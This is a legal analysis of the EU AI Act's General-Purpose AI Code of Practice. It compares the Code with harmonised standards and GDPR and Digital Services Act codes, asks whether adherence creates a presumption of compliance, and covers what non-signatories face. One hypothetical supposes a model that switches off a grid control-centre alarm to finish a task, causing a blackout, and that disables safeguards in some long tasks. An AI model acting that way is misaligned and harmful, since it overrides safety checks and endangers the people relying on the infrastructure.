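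Lawyers disagree about how far the first part of the judgment extends. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expected it to bring the courts and technical standardisation closer together. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* takes the narrower view that the phrase "part of Union law" concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts.

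The narrow view became harder to defend in March 2024, when the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission had refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court reasoned that these standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law is. The case did not concern questions from national courts.

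### Standards and common specifications for AI models

The AI Act extends this system from products to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in *Article 40*, a model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V (Articles 53 to 55), "to the extent that those standards cover" them. A standard that covers only model evaluation, for example, would give no presumption about cybersecurity.

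The Commission can also create a presumption without the standards bodies' help, by adopting common specifications. These are technical rules that it sets itself, in an implementing act on which the member states' committee votes. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has already requested a harmonised standard and one of the following applies:

- none of the standards bodies accepted the request;
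- they missed the deadline;
- the standard does not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard on the same obligations, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the advisory forum. If the Commission later publishes a reference to a suitable standard, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

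A provider that does not follow the common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes them a firmer benchmark than their status as a fallback suggests. Following them also gives a presumption of conformity, so the Commission's FAQ goes slightly too far in calling that presumption "unique to harmonised standards".

Article 56 does not attach a presumption to the common rules that the Commission may adopt if a code fails.

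### The state of work on standards in late 2026

No provider of a general-purpose AI model can yet benefit from a presumption under Article 40. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models. Without a request, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications for them either.

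The Commission wants to test the Code before requesting standards for AI models, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for models (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission can therefore argue that it may decide when to request standards for models.

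There is a good technical reason to wait. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, which concerns high-risk systems, describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", meaning they specify a result more than a method. Experts would struggle to do this for models with systemic risk, because they do not agree on how to measure many of the dangers or how much risk is acceptable. A standard could also make today's testing methods the norm just as better ones appear. But waiting leaves providers without the legal certainty the Act was meant to give them.

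EN 18286 covers quality management (the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant) and is for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). OpenAI could use it for a high-risk system of its own, but not to show that a model meets Article 55. Following an existing international standard would not create a presumption of conformity either. The Commission requested EN 18286 because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, do not match the AI Act's quality management requirements.

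Standards for general-purpose AI models would probably take years, judging by the work on high-risk systems. The Commission requested the first standards for those systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one, and most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the request to publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, a request for model standards in January 2027 would produce the first one around June 2030.

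In October 2026, the Commission proposed a faster system for setting standards, which would replace Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications, and let companies use interim results to support conformity. Interim results could matter most for AI models, since part of a standard might be useful before the whole is ready. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

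### Codes of conduct under the GDPR

Under Article 40 of the GDPR, trade associations and similar bodies can write codes of conduct for their sector. A data protection authority approves a code that provides sufficient safeguards. If the code concerns data processing in several member states, the authority must first get an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together.

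A company may use adherence to an approved code as "an element" in demonstrating that it:

- meets its general obligations as a controller, meaning a company that decides why and how to use personal data (Article 24(3));
- offers sufficient guarantees as a processor, meaning a company that handles data on a controller's behalf (Article 28(5));
- keeps the data secure (Article 32(3)).

"An element" is much weaker than a presumption. Suppose a hospital stores patient records with a company that adheres to the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which the Belgian data protection authority approved in 2021. The hospital can cite that adherence as evidence that it chose its supplier carefully. If the company then leaves the records open to anyone on the internet, the authority weighs the adherence along with the other evidence and can still find a breach.

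Adherence to an approved code of conduct can also affect fines under the GDPR. Article 83(2)(j) requires authorities to give it due regard both when they decide whether to fine a company and when they set the amount. The corresponding rule in Article 101 of the AI Act applies only to the amount. Neither law guarantees a reduction.

The GDPR also separates monitoring a code from enforcing the law. Under Article 41, the data protection authority accredits a body with the expertise and independence to check whether private-sector companies follow the code. The body handles complaints and can suspend or exclude a company from the code, but it cannot impose the GDPR's fines. The authority keeps all its powers and can revoke the body's accreditation.

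A monitoring body helps authorities check compliance with a code, but it may hesitate to expel members if it depends on their fees. The General-Purpose AI Code has no monitoring body, so the AI Office has to monitor adherence itself.

A code can also supply the safeguards that the GDPR requires for transfers of personal data outside the EU, which goes beyond providing evidence of compliance. For this, the Commission must have given the code general validity, and the recipient must make binding commitments to follow it. A company can refuse to join a code without penalty or explanation and demonstrate compliance in other ways.

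### Codes under the Digital Services Act

The codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act are the closest model for the General-Purpose AI Code. That Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as harm to elections. Under Article 45, the Commission and a board of national regulators must encourage voluntary codes of conduct. They must aim to ensure that these codes have clear objectives, performance indicators and regular reporting, much as Article 56 of the AI Act requires for codes of practice. They also assess the codes and publish their conclusions.

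According to Recital 104, adhering to a code and complying with it may count as an appropriate measure to mitigate risk, but participating in a code and implementing it "should not in itself presume compliance with this Regulation". A platform that does everything in the code could therefore still be in breach, for example if the code's measures do not work on its service.

The EU's disinformation code began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July 2025. The Commission called it a relevant benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Act's rules on disinformation risks.

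This change made signing more demanding. Under Article 37, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, which also covers their commitments under a code. If the result is not fully positive, the platform must respond to the auditors' recommendations within a month. The prospect of stricter supervision may have made companies more cautious. In January 2025 Google told the Commission it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking before the change took effect.

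Under recital 104, if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code and does not properly explain why, the Commission may consider the refusal when deciding whether the platform broke the law. The refusal is not a breach in itself. Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in May 2023. In December 2025, the Commission fined X EUR 120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for leaving the code.

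### The instruments compared

| | Harmonised standard | GDPR code | Digital Services Act code | General-Purpose AI Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Trade associations and similar bodies | Companies and other participants, with the Commission's encouragement | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed |
| Approval | The Commission publishes a reference in the Official Journal | A data protection authority approves it | The Commission and the board of regulators assess it | The Commission assesses it, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion |
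| Monitor | Authorities that supervise the product | An accredited body, alongside the data protection authority | The Commission and the board, with yearly audits of the largest platforms | The AI Office, with the Commission and the AI Board reviewing whether signatories achieve its objectives |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers | An element in demonstrating compliance, and a factor in fines | May count as an appropriate way to mitigate risk, without a presumption | Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and commitments are a factor in the amount of fines |
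| Effect of refusal | The company must show by other means that it meets the law | None, but the company must demonstrate compliance in other ways | An unexplained refusal may count against the platform | The provider must show alternative adequate means of compliance |

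## Does following the Code create a presumption of compliance?

Following the Code very probably does not create a presumption of compliance. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, the presumption comes from complying with harmonised standards, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators confirmed that codes of practice do not grant one. The Commission must still take adherence seriously as evidence, and may find it harder to justify fining a provider that follows the Code.

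### What Articles 53(4) and 55(2) provide

Article 53(4) concerns the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) concerns the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Otherwise, their wording in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) is almost identical. Both treat codes and standards differently:

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider gets | It "may rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance | Compliance with the standard "grants" it the presumption of conformity |
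| For how long | Until the publication of a harmonised standard | No limit |
| For which duties | Those in Article 53(1) or 55(1) | Those that the standard covers |

A provider that relies on the Code must convince the Commission that it complies, whereas under a presumption of compliance the Commission would have to prove a breach.

*Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* (ai-act-law.eu) makes the same distinction, stating that providers "should be able to rely on" codes, while compliance with a standard should "grant" the presumption.

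Neither article is well drafted. Both require providers to show alternative adequate means of compliance if they do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a standard. There is no standard for models yet, so on a literal reading even Google, which has signed the Code, would have to show alternative means. The legislators must have meant only providers that do neither.

It is also unclear whether the first standard would replace the whole Code. If that standard covers only model evaluation, a literal reading of the Act would also stop providers from relying on the Code for cybersecurity. Recital 117 suggests a more sensible reading, because it refers to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable to cover "the relevant obligations". Such a standard would presumably replace the Code only for those obligations.

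### The case against a presumption

The main argument against a presumption is that, of two neighbouring sentences on codes and standards, only the one on standards mentions it. If both had the same effect, the legislators would have had no reason to mention the presumption only for standards.

Elsewhere in the Act, EU legislators have created presumptions explicitly. Under Article 42, high-risk AI systems with certain cybersecurity certificates "shall be presumed to comply" with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a similar rule, under which high-risk systems that meet the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply". The same amendment left Articles 53(4) and 55(2) unchanged.

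Recital 41 of the amendment states more directly that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The member states introduced this statement. It was not in the Commission's proposal or in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text of 12 February. A later compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) contains it in the words the legislators eventually adopted.

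Recital 41 fits the wording of the articles. This weakens the objections a provider could raise, which are that recitals are not binding, that this one only explains why the Commission no longer needs to approve codes formally, and that legislators in 2026 cannot decide what their predecessors meant in 2024.

A presumption for codes would also make it too easy for the Commission to avoid the conditions for adopting common specifications. It can adopt common specifications only after a request for a standard has failed and the member states have voted, but it did not have to meet either condition to find the Code adequate.

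Three other arguments are weaker than they look:

- Codes are temporary, because providers can rely on them only until there is a standard. But common specifications are also a stopgap, and they do create a presumption.
- The Code contains a disclaimer, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But a presumption of conformity is not conclusive either, since authorities can rebut it. The independent experts who wrote the Code also had no power to decide what the Act means.
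- The AI Office must monitor compliance, including adherence to codes. But it would have to check adherence under a presumption too, just as authorities check whether toys really meet the toy standards.

The law firm DLA Piper concluded on its blog, Technology's Legal Edge, that following the Code creates no "legal presumption of conformity". The Commission takes the same view in its FAQ on standards. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, writes more cautiously that compliance with the 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content is not "final proof of legal conformity", which would still leave room for a rebuttable presumption.

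### The case for a presumption

The French law firm UGGC Avocats (2025) wrote in *AI Act* that following the Code should give providers "a presumption of compliance" with the duties the Code covers. The firm did not cite a provision of the Act for this claim.

Popular summaries can also give the impression that regulators will assume signatories comply. An online encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that signatories get more legal certainty than providers that "prove compliance in other ways". The article closely follows the European Commission, which wrote that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code". But the Commission only described a way of showing compliance.

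There are better arguments for a presumption in the Act itself. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers "rely on" a code. This right must give them something they would not otherwise have, and any company can already send the Commission whatever evidence it likes, so adherence itself must have some value as evidence. "Rely on" is also stronger than "an element", the wording the GDPR uses for its codes of conduct. However, adherence can be strong evidence without creating a presumption, so these arguments do not establish one.

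The words "alternative adequate means" are more helpful to signatories. They imply that the Code is an adequate means of compliance and that only providers that do not use it have to justify their own approach. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) writes in *EU AI Act* that those providers bear the burden of explaining how their measures meet the Act's requirements.

A signatory to the Code does not have to defend its choice of method, but it must still use the method properly. Similarly, a taxpayer who files on the official form does not have to justify the form but must still enter the correct figures.

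A signatory could also point out that the Commission and the AI Board compared the Code with Articles 53 and 55 and found that it adequately covers them. The Commission may seem to contradict itself if it then finds that a company that does everything in the Code has breached those articles. The law firm Reed Smith makes a related point about the labelling code, saying it carries "significantly greater weight" since the Commission and the Board found it adequate.

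The Commission assessed the Code's text before anyone had put it into practice. According to CADE, adherence "may serve as evidence of compliance", which falls short of a presumption. Under Recital 41, following a labelling code also creates no presumption, even though the Commission must now assess whether adherence to those codes is "adequate to ensure compliance". If a finding of adequacy creates no presumption, the weaker finding that the General-Purpose AI Code "covers" the duties can hardly create one.

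Until July 2026, signatories could also argue that the AI Act had omitted, perhaps deliberately, a statement like the one in recital 104 of the Digital Services Act that following that law's codes does not create a presumption of compliance. Recital 41 now provides such a statement.

The last argument is that, in practice, the Commission first checks whether providers adhere to the Code and expects to need more information from those that do not. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as close to "a baseline for proving compliance". Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, similarly expected that it could become a "regulatory benchmark" even if some companies refused to sign.

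Both are probably right about the Code's practical importance. A signatory that the AI Office trusts may never have to prove more than its adherence to the Code. But unlike a benchmark, a presumption would protect the company even after the Office had become suspicious.

A presumption would also help signatories less than they might expect. They would have to prove that they adhered to the Code, and many measures in the safety and security chapter require something "appropriate". A company needs much the same evidence to show that its safeguards are appropriate as to show that it has mitigated systemic risks under Article 55. The presumption would be more useful for the transparency chapter, which specifies the information a provider must document.

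### Adherence as a starting point for the evidence

On the most convincing reading, the Commission's assessment starts from adherence to the Code. A provider that shows it has followed the Code has made a good case that it complies with the duties the Code covers. The Commission then needs a specific reason to doubt this, such as a serious incident or a worrying result from its own tests. If it has one, the provider must respond, and the Commission weighs all the evidence.

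GDPR codes work similarly. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls them a blueprint for the AI Act's codes because they link voluntary commitments to supervision by an authority.

Suppose a signatory has completed the documentation form, but a customer complains that the description of the model's limitations is too vague. The complaint gives the AI Office a reason to ask questions. If the company shows that it gave the information in the form and that other customers could use it to build their products, the case would probably end there. If the company cannot answer the complaint, the Office can take that into account.

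Under a presumption, the Commission could not rely on a poor explanation alone. It would have to prove that the description did not meet the Act's requirements. A competition case shows why this difference matters. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), which concerned a cement cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence can require the other to explain. If the other side gives no explanation, the judges may consider the point proven.

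The Commission must still consider a provider's adherence to the Code, because EU administrative law requires it to examine the relevant evidence carefully and impartially and to give reasons for its decisions. If it decides that a signatory's measures were inadequate even though they followed the Code, it should explain why.

### A limit on the Commission's discretion

The European Commission may have limited its later options by promising to focus on adherence to the Code and to assume that new signatories are acting in good faith.

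The leading case is *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005). The Commission had fined producers of district heating pipes for a cartel, using guidelines that it published after the cartel had ended. The companies argued that they could expect the Commission to keep to its earlier, milder practice. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because companies must expect the Commission to change its policy on fines within the limits of the law.

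The Court also held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act. If it departs from those rules in a particular case without good reason, it may breach general principles of EU law, such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations, under which people can rely on clear promises from an authority.

To use this argument, a signatory would have to identify a published promise that covers its case. EU courts protect expectations only if the authority gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. A promise to "focus" on adherence does not stop the authority from looking at other things. The promise of good faith is also hedged, because the AI Office says only that it "will not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation as a broken commitment. Formal guidelines would probably count for more than an FAQ answer, but the guidelines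 do not promise that adherence will be enough either.

If a promise does cover the case, the Commission must give a good reason for departing from it. Suppose the AI Office demands many more documents from one signatory than from another with a nearly identical model and the same record of adherence. The first company could reasonably ask why, though the difference would clearly be justified if its model had just caused a serious incident.

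Legitimate expectations cannot override a clear provision of EU law. The Commission therefore cannot exempt signatories from Article 55 in an FAQ. It can also change its enforcement policy for the future, so a company that signed because of the current policy has no guarantee that the policy will last.

### A defence to negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently. A signatory could therefore admit that it broke the Act but argue that it took reasonable care by following a code the Commission had found adequate.

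The Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013). Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on prices for years. They relied on advice from a law firm and on an Austrian decision that treated the arrangement as a minor cartel, which national law allowed. The Court held that neither protected them from a fine, because a company that must have known its conduct restricted competition is at fault even if it misunderstood the law. The Austrian authorities could not create a legitimate expectation, since they had no power to decide that a company had not infringed EU competition law.

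A signatory is in a better position than the freight forwarders. The Commission, which enforces the rules on models, has itself found the Code adequate. The signatory's mistake may also be about the facts rather than the law. The freight forwarders knew they were fixing prices and misjudged whether this was legal, whereas a provider whose tests miss a dangerous behaviour does not know that its model is capable of it. Following a recognised testing procedure is good evidence that the provider was careful.

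The defence is much weaker if the provider misreads the law. For example, a company might believe that signing the Code frees it from publishing a training summary. *Schenker* suggests that it could not avoid a fine for that reason.

The Commission has to prove negligence, but the provider would need to show what it did and why it considered this sufficient. Internal emails could be decisive evidence. If managers ignored engineers' warnings that the tests were too easy, following the Code would not prove that the provider had been careful.

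Even if the defence fails, following the Code may still reduce the fine, as Latham & Watkins expects.

### Who must prove what

The readings divide the work of proving a case differently:

| Reading | What the provider must show | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|---|
| Full presumption | It adhered to the Code | The provider still breached Article 53 or 55 |
| Starting point for the evidence | It adhered to the Code and can answer specific doubts | There is a specific reason to doubt that adherence was enough |
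| Limit on discretion | A clear promise by the Commission covers its case | There is a good reason to depart from the promise |
| Defence to negligence | It had reasonable grounds for relying on the Code | The provider breached the Act intentionally or negligently |

Only the full presumption conflicts with recital 41. A provider could use the other arguments together, since they concern different parts of a case.

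Whether or not following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, the Commission would very probably have to prove a breach to impose a fine. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to competition fines, which are similar to fines under the AI Act, so any remaining doubt benefits the company. A presumption of conformity would therefore matter less in a fining case than the debate about it suggests. It would mainly stop the Commission from relying on a signatory's failure to explain itself.

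### A fully adherent signatory whose model causes a serious incident

Suppose a company releases a model with systemic risk in November 2026 and follows the whole Code. In April 2027, a Spanish electricity distributor uses the model to update software in its control centre. The model switches off an alarm to finish the task. Nobody notices a fault, and 200,000 homes lose power.

The company reports the incident on time. The AI Office then evaluates the model and finds that it disables safeguards in 4% of tasks that last more than twelve hours. The company's longest test lasted two hours. Its external evaluators considered this sufficient, and the Office agrees that the tests met the Code's requirements. Experts disagree about whether Article 55 required longer tests.

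The power cut does not by itself prove a breach, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to prevent every accident. Even without a breach, the Commission can request better safeguards under any of the readings if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The company might then have to block long tasks until it has fixed the problem.

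A full presumption would probably prevent a finding that the company breached Article 55. The Commission would have to prove that two-hour tests were inadequate when the company released the model, which would be difficult if independent experts disagreed. The 4% figure shows that the model is dangerous in long tasks, but not that a competent provider would have discovered this in 2026.

If adherence is only initial evidence of compliance, the company's explanation matters more. If the company could show that no reliable twelve-hour tests existed at the time and that it had told customers not to use the model for long unsupervised tasks, the Commission would struggle to establish a breach. But if the company had advertised the model for overnight work and could say only that the Code specified no test length, the Commission could reasonably conclude that the company had not assessed the risk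 properly.

The Commission's promise to focus on adherence would not change much, because the AI Office did check adherence first, and a power cut affecting 200,000 homes is a good reason to look further. The company could still object if the Commission treated it more harshly than another signatory in the same situation.

Even if the Commission found a breach, the company might avoid a fine by arguing that it was not negligent. It followed an adequate code, used external evaluators and sent the AI Office a Model Report that included its test results. This argument would be persuasive if nobody could have foreseen that the model behaved differently in longer tasks. It would be less persuasive if the company had advertised the model for overnight work, because it should then have considered how the model behaves after the first two hours.

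The readings therefore lead to different results mainly when the evidence is unclear. If the company had hidden a twelve-hour test in which the model disabled alarms, the Commission could prove a breach even if adherence created a full presumption of compliance. The Commission also wouldn't need to decide what adherence proves, because a company that hides test results does not adhere to the Code.

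### National courts and the Court of Justice

After the power cut, a Spanish frozen-food company might sue the provider for spoiled stock. Neither the Commission's opinion that the Code is adequate nor its promises about its own enforcement would bind the Spanish court, which would decide under Spanish law whether the provider was negligent.

A full presumption under EU law would only require the court to assume that the provider met its obligations under Article 55 until someone proved otherwise. The provider could still be liable under Spanish law, just as the presumption in *James Elliott* did not settle the dispute over cracked floors in Dublin.

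If following the Code is only evidence of compliance, the court can decide how much weight to give it. Latham & Watkins expects that adherence may reduce the risk of civil claims, partly because the documentation can help a provider defend itself. But the same documents could help a claimant if they show that the provider knew about the problem.

If the Commission had already found a breach in a formal decision, the Spanish court could not declare that decision invalid and would have to refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice. The Spanish court could also ask the Court of Justice what Articles 53(4) and 55(2) mean if it needed the answer to decide the claim, and Spain's highest court would normally have to do so.

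Only the Court of Justice can interpret the two articles in a way that binds everyone. A provider could raise the question by challenging a fine in the General Court and then appealing. But the Commission would have to accept that the provider followed the Code and still find a breach, which would be unusual. If the Commission found that the provider had not followed the Code, the judges could decide the case without ruling on what following the Code proves.

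## What happens to a provider that does not sign?

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as a signatory, and declining to sign is not a breach. But it must convince the Commission that its own measures fulfil those duties, and it can expect more questions.

### Alternative adequate means of compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require a provider that does not sign to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not define "adequate", set a deadline or prescribe a form.

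In its general FAQ, the European Commission describes what it expects:

1. The provider reports the measures it has implemented to the AI Office.
2. It explains how those measures ensure that it complies with its obligations, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures.

The European Commission lists these reports among the documents that providers, or their authorised representatives in the EU, should submit to the AI Office.

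The expectation that providers report without being asked comes from the guidelines and the FAQ, which are not binding. A provider could therefore send nothing and wait for questions. This would be risky because the Office would probably respond with a formal request for information, and the Commission can fine a provider that answers incompletely.

A company can also follow the whole Code without signing it. The Commission would still expect a report, but the gap analysis would be very short. The company could argue that the Commission should focus on its adherence, since the Commission promises this in its guidelines to providers that "adhere" to the Code.

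The Act does not require the Commission to approve a provider's alternative means of compliance, so a provider that receives no reply cannot assume that the Office is satisfied.

### A gap analysis for incident reporting

Suppose a Canadian company offers a model with systemic risk in the EU and has not signed the Code. Article 55(1)(c) requires it to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The company already has its own system for this and compares it with the Code:

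| The Code's measure | The company's substitute | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for incidents in sources such as media and police reports, and tell customers and users how to report them | Contracts oblige business customers to report suspected incidents within 24 hours | The contract clause and a log of last year's 31 reports | Incidents that customers do not notice, or that involve users of the company's free chatbot |
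| Send an initial report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Send an initial report within 72 hours, whatever the harm | The written procedure and the results of two drills | One day too slow for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over | Send updates when there is important news | The updates on one past incident | No limit on the time between updates |
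| Send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident | An outside engineering firm analyses the cause within 90 days | The contract with the firm and one earlier analysis | Up to 30 days later |

The Code's deadlines do not bind the company, so a gap in the last column is not automatically a breach. The company has to explain why its system still complies with Article 55.

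The later final report is easy to defend because the Office already knows about the incident by then, and an outside firm has less reason than the company's own engineers to blame the customer. The company could also argue that three days is still "without undue delay" for a power cut, but shortening the deadline to 48 hours would be simpler. The company should also set a maximum time between updates.

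The first gap is the most serious. If no customer reports a death, the company could miss it even if it was in every newspaper in the country. Fast deadlines do not help with incidents the company does not know about. It should also monitor the media and give chatbot users a way to report incidents.

The log and the drill results are better evidence than the contract clause and the written procedure because they show that people use the system.

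### More requests for information and model access

According to the European Commission, providers that do not adhere to the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models "throughout the entire model lifecycle" because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Office will typically need more detailed information, including on how they have modified their models.

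A signatory that makes its model much better at hacking would normally have to update its Model Report and send the new version to the Office. If a non-signatory makes the same change, the Office may learn of it only by asking.

The conditions for using these powers are the same whether or not a provider signs. The Office can test a model to check compliance only if the information it requested was insufficient, so a thorough report is probably the provider's best protection against having to share its model weights.

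### Signing some chapters, and withdrawing

A provider that signs only some chapters has to show by other adequate means that it meets the duties covered in the rest. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the AI Office can check its management of systemic risks against the Code, but xAI has to justify its own approach to documentation and copyright.

A provider whose models pose no systemic risk does not need the safety and security chapter. It can still sign the chapter voluntarily, but the Commission then expects it to say which models it will apply the chapter to.

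A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but its legal duties continue. It would then have to show that it complies by other adequate means, like any other non-signatory. Withdrawing would also do little to help it escape an investigation, because the Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, whether or not they have signed the Code.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code and mentions xAI separately. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

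The list used to be longer. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, and an earlier version of the European Commission's page had 28 besides xAI. Eight of those 28 are missing from the current version: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta is new. The Commission's page does not explain the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them because they do not provide general-purpose AI models.

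None of the eight is a leading model developer. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are on neither version of the list, and xAI has still signed only part of the Code, so no major developer seems to have changed its position in 2026.

### Meta

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as PPC Land reported. He warned that Europe's approach would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced models in Europe. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

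Kaplan has a point about the Code's scope, because it sets deadlines and procedures that the Act does not contain. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker. Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, but a company that designs its own measures knows even less about whether the Commission will accept them. The businesses' letter is more an argument for delaying the Act than for rejecting the Code.

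In July 2026 Meta signed the Commission's other code, on labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* calls the reversal "narrower than it looks", because Meta had refused a different code a year earlier.

Meta has since released more capable models. On 12 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had released Muse Wonder and claimed it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and Constantin thought Meta's obligations under the Act would depend on that.

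Whether Meta publishes Muse Wonder's weights probably matters little for its obligations, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026) had made this point about Muse Spark 1.3 a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it very probably poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. Meta would then owe the AI Office full documentation if it offered the model in the EU, even if anyone could download it. Publishing the weights could make a difference for smaller models, such as the 30-billion-parameter model Meta has already released openly.

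### Chinese and open-weight developers

Some companies that publish their models' weights have signed the Code, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. If a provider doesn't sign and its model qualifies for the open-source exemption, it has to show alternative adequate means of compliance only for the copyright policy, which is the only remaining duty that the Code covers.

The large Chinese developers have not signed either code. According to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, about 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by early August 2026, but none was a Chinese developer of large models. The only Chinese signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo.

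According to Huxiu, these developers may run into Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of advanced models abroad if they commit to the EU's rules to win customers there. If they stay out, they face higher compliance costs in the EU and have less say in how its rules develop. Huxiu was writing about the labelling code, but the same considerations seem to apply to the General-Purpose AI Code.

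The article also claims that advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have to meet all the duties for systemic risk. The Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations and has none for parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. With half as much data it would stay below the threshold, although the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

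A Chinese developer's decision not to sign can also affect its European customers. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products from design to disposal. The Act does not prohibit companies from using a non-signatory's model. But if the open-source exemption does not apply, a customer needs information from the developer to meet its own duties, and the developer has made no commitment under the Code to provide it. The customer would have to rely on its contract and Article 53, and could complain to the AI Office if the developer did not cooperate.

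### Is the Code really voluntary?

Critics can argue that a code is not really voluntary if companies that refuse to sign face closer supervision. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) call the Code "technically voluntary" but expect it to be the practical route for most providers because alternatives will face greater scrutiny. They also point out that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A provider that rejects the Code therefore still has a good reason to study it.

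The gap analysis uses the Code as a standard for companies that never agreed to it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so this is an informed view, but it is not the Office's own wording. Taken literally, it would go too far, because non-signatories may comply with Articles 53 and 55, as they must, without matching every measure in the Code.

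The member states and the European Parliament never voted on the Code's text. If the AI Office treated every departure from it as a defect, the independent experts who wrote it would in effect have made binding law.

The main argument for asking non-signatories more questions is that the Office has less information about them. Signatories of the safety and security chapter also have a lot of work to do, since they must send their Frameworks and Model Reports without being asked. A non-signatory that sends equally detailed documents gives the Office much less reason to ask for more. Both have the same legal duties. The Commission suggests the gap analysis only as an example of how to explain compliance.

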